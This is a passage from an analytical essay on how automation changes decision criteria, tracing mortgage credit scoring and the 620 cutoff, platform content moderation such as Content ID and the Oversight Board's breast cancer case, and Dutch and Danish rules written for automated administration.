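The move from underwriters' judgement to statistics was probably not a case of reshaping a procedure to fit what software could process. Programmers had first tried to copy underwriters' decisions in software. They found it hard to turn intuition into instructions, but their programs were fast and consistent. Lenders lost interest mainly because the programs reproduced underwriters' decisions, which did not predict default well. Software that imitated underwriters perfectly would have had the same fault.

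Choosing a ready-made score over fuller bureau data looks more like reshaping, since a single number is easy to feed into a program. But brokers also couldn't tamper with the score, and Poon found no record of which advantage mattered more. Freddie Mac didn't drift into either change. It had compared scores with foreclosures and found that borrowers below 620 were about 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those above 660.

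### From screening to pricing

Poon argues more broadly that the score changed what lenders meant by risk. Under what she calls control by screening, a lender tries to keep risk low by separating people who deserve a loan from people who don't. Under control by risk, the lender places everyone on a scale of risk and charges them accordingly. A borrower with a score of 580, whom a screening lender would have refused, can then get a loan at a higher price.

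Freddie Mac used credit scores for screening. Other lenders used the same scores to design loans for people who scored below its cutoffs, and investors used them to compare bundles of these loans. Private companies issued $37 billion of securities backed by subprime mortgages in the first quarter of 2003 and $114 billion in the first quarter of 2006. Two Standard & Poor's employees studied 9.3 million mortgages and found that lenders had matched interest rates to scores more closely since 1998, especially outside the prime market. As Poon notes, their study is somewhat circular, because it uses FICO scores to judge whether a market organised around FICO scores was rational.

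If Poon is right, the purpose of the decision changed along with the criterion. A screening lender wants each borrower to repay, while a pricing lender can accept many defaults as long as the other borrowers pay enough to cover them. Borrowers who default may still lose their homes, even if the lender accurately predicted how many would.

Her history is good evidence that scores made this market possible, but weaker evidence that they caused the boom that ended in 2007. Foote and colleagues found that the average size of new mortgages rose proportionally across all income groups during the boom, which suggests widespread optimism about house prices rather than looser standards for poorer borrowers.

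### Underwriters against the software

The best evidence for scoring comes from a direct test. Sometime after 1994, Freddie Mac bought about 1,000 loans from a large lender, and its inspectors reported that the loans fell outside its guidelines. Staff scored 700 of them on the one-page scorecard in a few hours. Underwriters then spent six months re-examining all 1,000. Each method accepted about half. Over the loans' first three years, foreclosures were almost three times as common among those the scorecard rejected as among those it accepted. The loans the underwriters accepted did no better than the ones they rejected.

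Foote and colleagues also report how two versions of Freddie Mac's underwriting software classified these loans. In their figures, a delinquency rate of 1 means that borrowers fell 90 days behind as often as borrowers in the whole sample did.

| | Share of loans accepted | Delinquency rate of accepted loans |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 |
| 1995 software | 44.8% | about 0.2 |
| 2000 software | over 87% | 0.70 |

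The underwriters and the 1995 software accepted similar numbers of loans but disagreed on 48.3% of the sample. Of all the loans in the sample, the software accepted 20.8% that the underwriters had rejected and rejected 27.5% that they had accepted. If both had picked loans at random in the same proportions, they would have disagreed on about 50%, so their criteria were almost unrelated. The software's choices did better in the repayment records.

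The test has weaknesses. Freddie Mac was judging its own product. A lender had already approved every loan, so the results don't show how well underwriters could spot hopeless applications. By 2000 the company also knew the outcomes of many of these loans, and it may have used them to develop its later software. But none of this explains why the loans the underwriters rejected performed slightly better than the ones they accepted.

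More accurate predictions allowed Freddie Mac to accept more borrowers. An early example was Louise Beyler, a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and wanted a $105,500 house. The payments would have taken nearly 45% of her income, and many lenders would have refused, but she got approval in three days. But the gains were uneven. After 1994, home ownership among households headed by someone aged 25 to 29 rose sharply for those who had been to college and barely moved for the rest. This fits with current income counting for less in loan decisions, since it had held back young people with good prospects.

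Lenders' judgement could also be unfair. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1996), by Alicia Munnell and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared lenders' decisions on white, Black and Hispanic applicants. Lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants about 18 percentage points more often than white applicants, and about 8 points more often after the researchers allowed for credit history, debts and other differences. Critics disputed the data and the choice of controls, but the study is still important evidence that discretion did not always favour applicants with unusual circumstances.

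A common score doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, because lenders can still charge unequal prices when approval is automated. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Robert Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates than white borrowers who posed the same risk. On loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was similar at online and traditional lenders.

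### Why defaults jump at 620

Benjamin Keys and colleagues found in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010) that, among subprime loans with little documentation, borrowers with scores just above 620 defaulted roughly 10% to 25% more often than those just below it, although a higher score should mean less risk.

More careful checks below 620 could produce this pattern. Suppose 100 people apply with a score of 619 and another 100 with 621, and ten in each group would default if given a loan. The lender investigates the 619 group and turns away 30 people, including six of the ten. Four of the remaining 70 default, or 5.7%, compared with 10% of the 621 group, all of whom get loans.

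Keys and colleagues blamed securitisation, the bundling of loans into securities for investors. They argued that investors more readily bought loans to borrowers with credit scores above 620, and that a lender who could soon sell a loan had less reason to check things investors wouldn't see, such as the borrower's job security. If they are right, lenders stopped gathering useful evidence once the score was enough to sell the loan, and more borrowers defaulted as a result. That would support the argument that criteria come to match the available records and lose something important. It would also come close to harmful drift if nobody had weighed the extra defaults, although the pressure came from the sale of loans as much as from any software.

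In *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2014), Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman traced the jump to the underwriting guidelines of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Lenders looked harder at borrowers below 620 because they were following those guidelines. Bubb and Kaufman also found jumps in default among loans that were no easier to sell above 620 than below it. On their reading, lenders used the cut-off to decide where to spend effort. Detailed checks cost money, so it can make sense to stop doing them above some score. Bubb and Kaufman therefore did not take the jump as evidence that selling loans made lenders careless.

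In its 1995 letter, Freddie Mac asked for exactly this difference in scrutiny years before the subprime boom, which supports Bubb and Kaufman. The letter rules out drift at Freddie Mac, but it covered only loans that Freddie Mac might buy. Subprime lenders who sold to other investors may have copied the cutoff without asking whether it suited their borrowers.

The checks below 620 reduced defaults, so on either reading they must have found something the score had missed. This is hard to reconcile with the underwriters' poor results in Freddie Mac's test, unless the two groups were doing different work. The underwriters in the test graded files that other people had put together, whereas a lender examining a new applicant can ask for payslips or telephone an employer. Human reviewers may add most when they collect new facts, and little when they weigh facts that a scorecard already uses.

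### Scoring in Regulation B

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Credit scoring was fairly new when officials drafted the rule in the mid-1970s. According to BankersOnline, a site for bank compliance staff, the officials defined credit scoring carefully to ensure fair treatment and support sound lending decisions.

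The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates an applicant's creditworthiness "mechanically", using key attributes of the applicant and the transaction. To qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", the system must be based on data comparing creditworthy applicants with others from a reasonably recent period. Its developers must use accepted statistical methods, and the lender must check regularly that it still predicts well. A system that does not meet these requirements counts as judgemental, even if a computer runs it.

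*Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, published by BankersOnline, says the distinction matters only for the use of age. The Federal Reserve (2010) told Congress that lenders may use age as a predictive factor in a scoring system that meets the definition, though not race, religion, national origin or sex. They may not count age against anyone aged 62 or over. A lender may therefore use age against 25-year-olds if its validated model finds that they are bad risks, but a loan officer who only suspects this may not. The law permits the criterion because of the method that produced it, and requires proof that the method works, which it doesn't require of a loan officer's judgement.

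### Reasons for a refusal

A lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The reasons must be specific. Under the regulation, as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*, it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders therefore use reason codes, which link factors in the score to standard phrases such as "length of residence".

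The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, suggests ways to choose the reasons for a denial. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose a lender's pass mark is 110, and an applicant gets 10 points for length of residence, 25 for card balances and 60 for payment history, a total of 95. People who just passed averaged 25, 30 and 57. The applicant is 15 points behind on residence and 5 behind on balances, so those are the reasons, with residence first. The lender may instead use the average for everyone who applied. The bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help.

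The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must match the factors it scored, but the lender need not explain how or why those factors affected the decision. A notice can say "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's was too short. The lender must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if its connection with repayment is unclear. If a person made the decision, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed. If an application's score falls in a grey band between approval and refusal and a person then refuses it, the reasons must come from both the scoring and that person's review.

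A reason code can help an applicant correct a wrong address history, but it is little use to someone who thinks length of residence shouldn't count at all. Still, an inspector can recalculate the points to check whether the stated reason is true, which is difficult when the only record of the reason is a loan officer's memory.

These rules remain in force. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, last checked for updates in August 2026, still includes the sample refusal forms and the statement that lenders need not explain how a factor affected the decision.

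### New scores and the end of the 620 minimum

A credit score of 620 began as a mark for closer review, but by 2025 it had become a fixed minimum in Fannie Mae's software, Desktop Underwriter. Joint borrowers needed an average of at least 620. Fannie Mae removed this minimum for new applications from 16 November 2025 and replaced it with a standard based on the software's own assessment of credit risk, according to its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025). WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025) reports that Freddie Mac had made a similar change earlier that year.

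Bill Pulte, head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the companies, called this a "small or nothing deal for underwriting" in Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*. That is plausible because, by Poon's account, Fannie Mae had removed FICO scores from the software's own risk assessment by about 2000. Lenders still had to submit the scores, and Poon inferred that investors needed them to compare securities. Lenders must still request scores for every borrower, although the minimum is gone. Borrowers have lost a threshold they could check themselves and now depend on a calculation they can't reproduce, though it may judge some of them more accurately.

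Two new credit scoring models, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, track how a borrower's balances change over time instead of using balances from a single date. When FHFA announced them in April 2026, it predicted in *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* that they would help millions of people who reliably pay rent qualify for mortgages. MBA Newslink's *Breaking Advocacy Update* reported that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would begin with 21 approved lenders using VantageScore. FHFA opened VantageScore 4.0 to all lenders in September, according to *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately* (Once, 2026).

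VantageScore quickly became common, appearing in 37% of Desktop Underwriter's conventional applications in September 2026, according to *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026). The first pilot loans using FICO 10T are planned for December 2027, and general use for September 2028. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, will accept both models from January 2027. *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026) reports that the FHFA tentatively plans to retire the classic FICO score in 2028.

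The same borrower can get very different scores from FICO and VantageScore. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage told Once's publication that a borrower might have a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, and that the higher score can save them thousands of dollars in fees. A loan originator said that borrowers with long credit records, like her, may score lower on VantageScore than on classic FICO. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have unified their pricing for the two scores, according to *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* (Sinnock, 2026). If lenders can choose whichever score is higher for each borrower, the average risk at any given score will rise, even if both models are accurate.

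Investors have also had to adapt. In June, *Securitized market stepping up preparations for new scores* (Sinnock, 2026) described efforts to work out how the new scores compare with classic FICO.

This change of criterion is unusually easy to check. In July 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published FICO 10T scores for loans they acquired between April 2013 and September 2025. Researchers can choose any cut-off, find the cases the new criterion would decide differently, and see which of those borrowers repaid, though the data cover only people who got a loan.

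## Content moderation and rules that software can apply

Content moderators receive posts too fast to read them all, whereas a mortgage lender can take days over an application. Lenders also eventually learn who repays, but no later event proves that a post should have stayed up. *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (Gillespie, 2018) quotes a Twitter executive's 2014 estimate that about 150,000 tweets a month would need attention even if 99.999% were harmless. If volume alone forces organisations to fit their criteria to software, the effect should be visible on social media platforms.

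### Rules that strangers could apply alike

Facebook's moderators started with very loose standards. Before 2008, their training consisted largely of one instruction, to take down a post if it made them feel bad. A page of internal guidance listed things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people, without explaining why.

Dave Willner, who joined Facebook's small moderation team in 2009, saw that a larger and more varied staff would not apply broad rules consistently. If he told forty moderators to delete all racist speech, they would disagree about what was racist. He wrote roughly 15,000 words of rules based on things a moderator could observe. He later explained that nobody can apply a rule against photos of ugly clothes, but anyone can apply a rule against photos of orange hats. Facebook was starting to send moderation work to contractors abroad, and it wanted the same decision whoever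 looked at the post. YouTube's rules also became more detailed. Its moderators had a single page of bullet points in mid-2006 and a six-page booklet a few months later, which grew into a long list of rules and exceptions as uploads multiplied.

Some of the new rules changed the criterion. Facebook's moderators treated a threat as credible, and removed it, if it specified any three of a time, a place, a method and a target. This rule would remove a joke about ambushing a friend at the pub on Friday with a water pistol, which has all four, but would leave up a violent man's message to his former wife saying "you know what's coming", which specifies only a target.

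The rule on bullying changed because moderators couldn't see the evidence they needed. Bullying usually involves a difference in power and a history between two people, and neither is visible to a moderator looking at one reported post. Jud Hoffman, who ran Facebook's policy team, recalled that the team generally settled on removing a post if a private individual reported that it was about them and they didn't like it. He was sure that people exploited this rule.

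The rules were for human moderators, so these changes were not reshaping in the sense used here. They suggest that having a large, scattered workforce can lead a company to replace standards with rules, even when software plays no part. Facebook would probably have written rules like the orange-hat one even if no program to recognise hats existed. Centralisation mattered as well as volume. On a small forum, as Gillespie points out, moderators and regular users knew each other and could argue over hard cases together. Facebook, by contrast, applied one rulebook worldwide.

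Moderators also worked without much of the context that might have given a person an advantage over a program. Gillespie describes reviewers who had seconds for each complaint and usually saw the image without the page it came from. A user who was appalled by a video had to report it through a menu, so the reviewer received a category and a time code. Moderators already had little discretion by the time software took over some of their decisions.

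But software can't necessarily apply a rule just because it is detailed. Facebook's rules banned female nipples but made exceptions for health campaigns, among other things. A person can usually recognise a health campaign at a glance, but software's ability to do so depends on the technique it uses.

### What matching and classification can decide

Platforms use software to match a post with something already on a list or to predict whether a new post belongs to a forbidden category. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) explains how both methods work.

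The simplest form of matching uses a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. With a cryptographic hash, identical files give identical strings, but changing the colour of one pixel gives a completely different string, so anyone could evade the check by adding a border. Platforms therefore mostly use perceptual hashes, which are based on features people notice, such as shapes in a picture, so an altered copy still gets a similar hash.

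A hash match shows that a post is a copy of a listed item, but not why somebody posted it. This is enough for images of child abuse, which are illegal whatever the reason for posting them. PhotoDNA, Microsoft's matching system, checks uploads against a database of such images. Terrorist videos are harder to moderate this way because the reason for posting them can matter. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch in 2019, people tried to upload the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times in 24 hours, more than any team of reviewers could have handled. Software blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts, and the company added the hashes of some 800 versions to a database it shared with other platforms. But Facebook had traditionally allowed terrorist imagery when a reputable news organisation used it or when someone posted it to condemn the group, and a copy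 posted for those reasons has the same hash as one posted in support.

Audio and video fingerprinting lets software match uploads that resemble a work as well as those that copy it. YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with reference files that copyright holders supply. An audio fingerprint may record which frequencies are present at each moment, so the system can recognise both a live performance of a song and a copy of the recording.

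A match does not prove infringement, because copyright law allows some uses without permission, for purposes such as parody and education. American law calls this fair use. If a critic shows twenty seconds of a film to explain why the scene fails, and someone else posts the same twenty seconds without comment, both clips match the film's fingerprint equally well. A fingerprint also cannot show who owns the material. YouTube's copyright report for the second half of 2023 describes a news channel that included public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover in a reference file. The system then made claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's own.

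A classifier can judge posts that don't resemble anything on a list. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, for instance as "nudity" or "not nudity", and it scores each new post by how closely the post resembles the examples with a given label. The platform chooses the score at which it will act. Language is difficult to classify because the same word can be an insult from one person and a reclaimed term from another, and the classifier may have no information about the speaker.

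Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Gillespie cites a nudity detector whose makers claimed that it caught 94% of nude images and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. Suppose that 10,000 of a million uploaded images are nude. The detector catches 9,400 of them but also flags 49,500 images that aren't nude, so 84% of its flags are wrong. These errors mostly waste reviewers' time if a person checks every flag, but software that removes whatever it flags would wrongly take down all 49,500 images.

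Platforms with billions of posts have kept people in some moderation decisions and not others, so volume alone evidently does not dictate the choice. In 2016 Facebook's software was reporting more offensive photos than users were, but it passed them to human reviewers. In 2018 the company's classifier for terrorist content ranked posts for specialist reviewers and removed them automatically only when its score was very high. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from the German internet research institute HIIG, describes a similar division of labour today, with software sorting the posts and people taking unclear or sensitive cases. It adds that this does not always free up as much time for difficult decisions as platforms hope.

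### Billions of claims and few disputes

YouTube's Content ID software makes the first decision in nearly every copyright case on the site. It accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions there in 2025, on behalf of just 4,454 active rightsholders, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. The table compares the 2025 figures with those from YouTube's report for the second half of 2023.

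| | July–December 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1.02 billion | 2.50 billion |
| Claims disputed | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| Disputes the uploader won | 66% | 67% |
| Appeals the uploader won | 54% | 75% |

The claimant decides each dispute, and no independent person compares the two videos, so the second row doesn't reliably show an error rate of at most half a per cent. The uploader wins if the claimant gives up the claim or fails to answer within 30 days. An uploader may therefore win only because nobody at a record company opened the message, and loses if the claimant still disagrees.

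Uploaders also have reasons to leave a wrong claim alone. In over 90% of cases, rightsholders choose to take the advertising revenue, which may be a few pennies for a home video with a song in the background. A more ambitious uploader may be afraid to object, because YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* explains that the claimant can respond with a formal removal request. A valid request takes the video down and can put a copyright strike on the channel. In the second half of 2023, uploaders appealed only 6% of the disputes they lost, although more than half of all appeals succeeded. Other uploaders cut out the claimed clip, and YouTube counts those claims as unchallenged.

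EFF, an American digital rights group, made a related argument about the figures for early 2021, which were much the same. It said that creators have nowhere comparable to take their videos, so their continued uploading doesn't show that they are content with the system.

The dispute rate is a poor measure of how many claims are wrong. Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes in 2025, but if just 1% of the 2.49 billion undisputed claims were also wrong, that would add another 25 million. To find the real error rate, YouTube could have copyright lawyers examine a random sample of claims, including undisputed ones. The lawyers would need to judge separately whether the software identified the right work and whether the claimant was entitled to object to this use of it. The software could identify works almost perfectly even if many claimants had no right to object.

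Content ID also changed when people consider fair use. A rightsholder who sends a formal removal request must first consider whether fair use or a similar exception applies. A Content ID claim can start automatically when an upload resembles a reference file, and fair use comes up only if the uploader disputes the claim.

Gorwa and colleagues regard Content ID as heavily tilted towards copyright holders, and that tilt was deliberate. YouTube began experimenting with the system in 2006 as media companies grew more hostile, and Viacom sued the company for infringement the following year. Content ID also has an advantage over the legal procedure, because a removal request takes a video down, while most Content ID claims leave it up and send the advertising money to the claimant. An uploader who has no right to a song may prefer that outcome, but a critic whose review was fair use loses income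 either way.

### The breast cancer photographs

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture for the country's breast cancer awareness month. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, with short captions. Five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity detected and removed the post.

Facebook, which owned Instagram, allowed this under its written nudity standard, which banned uncovered female nipples but made an exception for health-related situations and gave breast cancer awareness as an example. The user appealed without success. Facebook had publicly acknowledged that the pandemic had reduced its capacity for reviews and that not every appeal would get human review. The user then turned to the Oversight Board, which Facebook had set up to review its moderation decisions. After the board took the case, Facebook restored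 the post in early December, when the campaign was over.

Facebook admitted the mistake and asked the Oversight Board to drop the case. It also argued that the board should consider only the outcome, not whether a person or a program had made the decision. The board refused, reasoning in *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* that when removal is entirely automated, the policies are "essentially embedded into code" and may be inseparable from it.

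A criterion changes on paper when someone rewrites the rule, as Willner did at Facebook and the Danish ministry did for its low-emission zones. It can also change only in operation, when the text stays the same but something else now decides the cases. Nobody can detect this second kind of change by reading the rule. A Brazilian health campaigner who read Facebook's nudity standard, for example, would have concluded that the picture was allowed.

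One wrongful removal, however, does not prove that the criterion had changed. The words "Breast Cancer" appeared on the image in Portuguese, and the software failed to recognise them. If it usually read such captions and missed this one, it made an ordinary mistake about the evidence. But if it could not read captions of this kind, or did not use them, it would have removed similar posts every time. In practice, the criterion would then have been a ban on visible female nipples, with an exception only for people who managed to reach a human reviewer.

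Facebook called the removal an enforcement error, which favours the first explanation. But it learned of the error only through the board, so it is doubtful that the company was tracking how often the exception failed. It is also unclear whether this was drift. Somebody at Facebook chose to let the classifier remove posts without review, and may have accepted some wrongful removals in order to catch intimate images posted without consent, one of the reasons Facebook gave for its nudity rule. The board's decision does not show whether anyone considered health campaigns. The board answered that separate rules cover non-consensual intimate images, so Facebook should enforce those rules instead of removing too much under the nudity rule.

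The board's recommendations would have produced the missing evidence. It asked Facebook to keep auditing a representative sample of automated removals, and to publish how many removals it made under each rule and what share human reviewers reversed. It also asked for better detection of text on images, so that the software would not wrongly flag awareness posts, and for a human appeal for anyone whose post the software removed as nudity. Better text detection would keep the written criterion and improve the evidence used to apply it. A human appeal would restore the written criterion only for users who appeal, and in this case an appeal would have been useful only if it happened within weeks.

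In a later decision about a post on breast self-examination, the Oversight Board referred to the same recommendations. This suggests that the problem continued after the first case, although two posts are too few to show how common it was.

### What Europe's database records

Since then, the EU's Digital Services Act has required platforms to give users a statement of reasons each time they remove a post, limit its reach or suspend an account. Platforms must also send these statements to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls this revolutionary, because platforms' earlier reports gave only totals for periods of six months or more.

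The platform fills in much of a database entry by choosing answers from fixed lists. It records the restriction it imposed, the type of content, and whether it considered the content illegal or only a violation of its own terms. It also selects a category of violation and states whether it found the post by automated means and whether the decision was fully, partly or not at all automated. It gives the facts and the explanation in free-text fields.

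Early studies found that the data was plentiful but had serious weaknesses. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) examined 156 million statements from two months. Platforms had detected and decided most cases automatically, but X reported using no automation. TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. One of the most common reasons platforms gave was that the content fell outside the scope of their service, a reason so broad that it works much like a catch-all.

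*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined the 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first hundred days. It compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a considerable part of the data was inconsistent, most of all at X. It also found that the database's structure did not fully suit what platforms needed to report. The share of decisions that platforms describe as automated is therefore a rough estimate at best.

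The categories also differ from the rules that platforms apply. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to connect the database's categories with the platforms' terms and conditions, which would be unnecessary if each entry identified the exact rule. An entry for the Brazilian post could correctly record sexual content, automated detection and a fully automated decision, but readers would not suspect that an exception applied unless the platform explained the picture's purpose in the free text.

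None of this shows that platforms have changed their rules to suit the database. They fill in the form after making a decision, so they can keep their own rules and translate the result into the Commission's categories. If they began rewriting their terms to follow those categories, the database would be influencing the rules. Researchers could check for this by comparing successive versions of the terms.

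### Turning the automation down

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since shown that a platform can reduce its reliance on automated checks. On 7 January 2025 it announced that its software would keep searching for terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, but that it would wait for somebody to report a post before acting on less serious violations. It would also require more certainty before removing anything. The company estimated that one or two of every ten removals it made in December 2024 might have been mistakes.

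In May 2025 Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. These figures fit the expected trade-off, in which a more cautious system removes fewer posts by mistake but misses more harmful ones. But Meta was judging its own mistakes, and it had also loosened its written rules on hateful conduct in January. Some posts it would once have removed no longer broke any rule, so the effect of reducing automation can't be separated from the effect of the rule change.

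Meta made the change quickly because it controlled both the software and the scores at which the software acted. It could change which posts were removed without rewriting the rule on bullying. For the same reason, it could increase the automation again and users would see no difference in the published standards.

When platforms automate less, people may not review everything the software used to check. A cruel post in a closed group, for example, may go unreviewed if nobody reports it. A system based on reports depends on who sees the posts and what they object to, and Hoffman's experience with bullying suggests that some people will report posts merely because they dislike them.

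Content ID would be harder to scale back. By the end of 2024 it had paid rightsholders more than $12 billion in advertising revenue, and some of them now treat unauthorised uploads as a source of income. YouTube could require closer matches or have a person consider fair use before each claim, but either change would cost those companies money, and YouTube built the system partly to keep such companies from suing.

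## Laws and benefit rules changed for automated decisions

Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube can change their own moderation rules, but a government agency needs parliament to change who qualifies for a pension or owes the state money. If the agency's computers can't process the criterion in the law, the agency can ask for a new law or apply a different criterion without one. Denmark's policy is to change the law. Australia applied a different criterion without changing the law in the debt-recovery scheme it began in 2015, now known as Robodebt.

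### From caseworkers to system designers

Officials at the Dutch State Student Grants Department once decided whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how they used this discretion. The officials knew many of the students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

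The department installed computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. To print decisions from templates, officials had to sort cases into fixed categories. They then knew which facts each category required, so they could standardise the forms too. The growing number of applicants also led them to standardise. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject the decision the computer proposed. In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out in detail how applications were to be assessed, and form processors replaced the officials. After that, a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

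Bovens and Zouridis call an agency "street-level" when the officials who deal with citizens also decide their cases. In a screen-level agency, staff still handle cases, but a program makes most of the decision. By 2002 the grants office was becoming a system-level agency, where students enter their own data and staff maintain the software.

Discretion then moves to the people who design the system, since they have to turn vague legal terms into exact instructions. For example, the designers of the grants system had to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. A designer's misreading of a rule affects everyone, rather than just one caseworker's clients, until somebody challenges it.

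Dutch law on speeding fines and the computer system for issuing them changed together. Until 1990, police officers could let a driver off with a warning, and prosecutors could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. A new law then introduced fixed administrative fines, which a central agency sends out using camera data and which are no longer reduced for a missing sign.

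Both examples come from large offices that handle thousands of similar cases. Bovens and Zouridis leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. They cite research showing that the legal quality of decisions improved in comparable agencies when software fully supported them. Applicants can therefore gain from the shift, but someone has to check the designers' choices. In the grants office, software had narrowed officials' discretion years before parliament wrote the narrower procedure into law.

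### Denmark's policy for new laws

Denmark tries to deal with these choices while it is drafting a law. In January 2018 all the parties in parliament agreed that ministries should write new bills so that authorities could administer them digitally. This applied to bills introduced after 1 July that year. Seven principles set out what makes a law "digital-ready":

1. The rules are simple and clear.
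2. People can communicate with the authorities digitally, with an alternative for those who can't.
3. Authorities can process cases automatically, at least in part, using objective criteria where appropriate.
4. Authorities share concepts and reuse each other's data.
5. They handle data securely.
6. They use existing public IT, such as the national digital login.
7. They can use IT to prevent fraud and errors.

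The government gave its reasons in a policy paper on the Danish Agency for Digital Government's website. It argued that rules with many exceptions and unclear terms lead to long waits and may be one reason public IT projects fail, and that simpler rules would give staff more time with citizens. The concern about IT was well founded. Gøtze (2024), in *Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law*, puts the cost of dealing with one failed system for collecting tax debts at about €200 million.

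The principles of automatic processing and shared data influence criteria the most. For instance, official guidance recommends "more than 250 calendar days a year" over "most of the year". Someone with 200 days would meet the old wording but not the new one. The guidance also tells ministries to use concepts and time periods that match existing data sources. Under the guidance, ministries should still weigh these principles against the need for professional judgement and legal protection.

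Ministries must describe in a bill's notes how the bill will work in practice, including whether it follows the principles. They must also send drafts to a small secretariat in the Agency for Digital Government, normally six weeks before public consultation. The secretariat makes recommendations, but the ministry decides.

A ministry that departs from a relevant principle should explain why in the notes. According to Gøtze, the notes contain no corresponding comment when a bill gives up discretion. Members of parliament may therefore learn why one rule still needs human judgement, but not what is lost when another rule removes it.

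The Agency for Digital Government evaluated the policy in 2021. The secretariat had commented on 218 of the 519 bills introduced in two parliamentary years.

| | 2018–19 | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Bills sent to the secretariat | 118 | 100 |
| Sent on time | 22% | 10% |
| Automatic processing was relevant | 46% | 52% |
| Bill followed that principle | 9% | 31% |

The agency attributed the late bills in the second year partly to the 2019 election, which left less time for drafting. The sharp rise in the last row suggests that the policy affected how ministries wrote laws, at least in the secretariat's own judgement. But these figures don't measure how many people would get a different decision under the new wording.

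Senior officials told the evaluators that many essential choices were made earlier, when parties negotiated the political agreement behind a bill. Three-quarters said the practical consequences could not be identified at that stage, though judging from the percentages, it appears that only about eight officials answered.

Some measures suit the policy well. In 2020 parliament gave a one-off payment of 1,000 kroner to about 2.2 million people on pensions, student grants and other benefits. A program drew up the list of recipients from public registers and paid most of them without an application. Anyone left out because of a register error could apply. Asking everyone to apply would have delayed the payments without making them fairer.

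### Who made the choices

Plesner and Justesen (2022), in *The Double Darkness of Digitalization*, examined who decides what a digital-ready law will say. They used 12 interviews from 2017–18 with managers in the state administration and did seven more in 2019 with people including lawyers, a mathematician and a manager at a software company.

The mathematician described meetings in which a representative of the political side said what he wanted and the technical team showed what the data could support. They would agree on something to try, then review it ten days later. The proxies used in such a model can decide who qualifies for what, but only a few people here saw them being chosen.

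Lawyers found it hard to check the technical work. One described developers who handed over 500 slides and asked for objections within a week. The lawyers replied with a long list of reservations. The developers then told a manager, who knew little about law or IT, that the lawyers thought the plan looked good and that the developers had tried to deal with the reservations. Another adviser recalled a system that had produced unlawful results. The adviser thought its designers hadn't wanted this but had assumed that the supplier or the legal department had the matter under control.

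Plesner and Justesen conclude that responsibility for political choices had become fragmented. They found no sign that anyone was deliberately hiding decisions or bypassing democracy. The required notes and the secretariat were supposed to make clear who was responsible, but ministry lawyers with tight deadlines often saw digitalisation as somebody else's job.

This supports the premise that nobody with authority weighs what will be lost in a change, because it shows how that can happen in a well-run administration. But the evidence is limited. The study covered officials and experts but not members of parliament, some of the most striking accounts come from only two or three people, and it doesn't trace a particular proxy from a developer's model into a law.

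### The early pension

Before the 2019 election, Denmark's Social Democrats promised a right to early retirement for people who had started work young. The face of the campaign was Arne Juhl, a brewery worker with bad knees, according to Nordic Labour Journal's *Danish state pension reform aims to help worn-out workers*. Denmark already had pensions for people too worn out to work, but these required an assessment. The party wanted a right that depended on years worked. In a later proposal, it said people should be able to decide for themselves when to stop, and not only once their body or mind had worn out.

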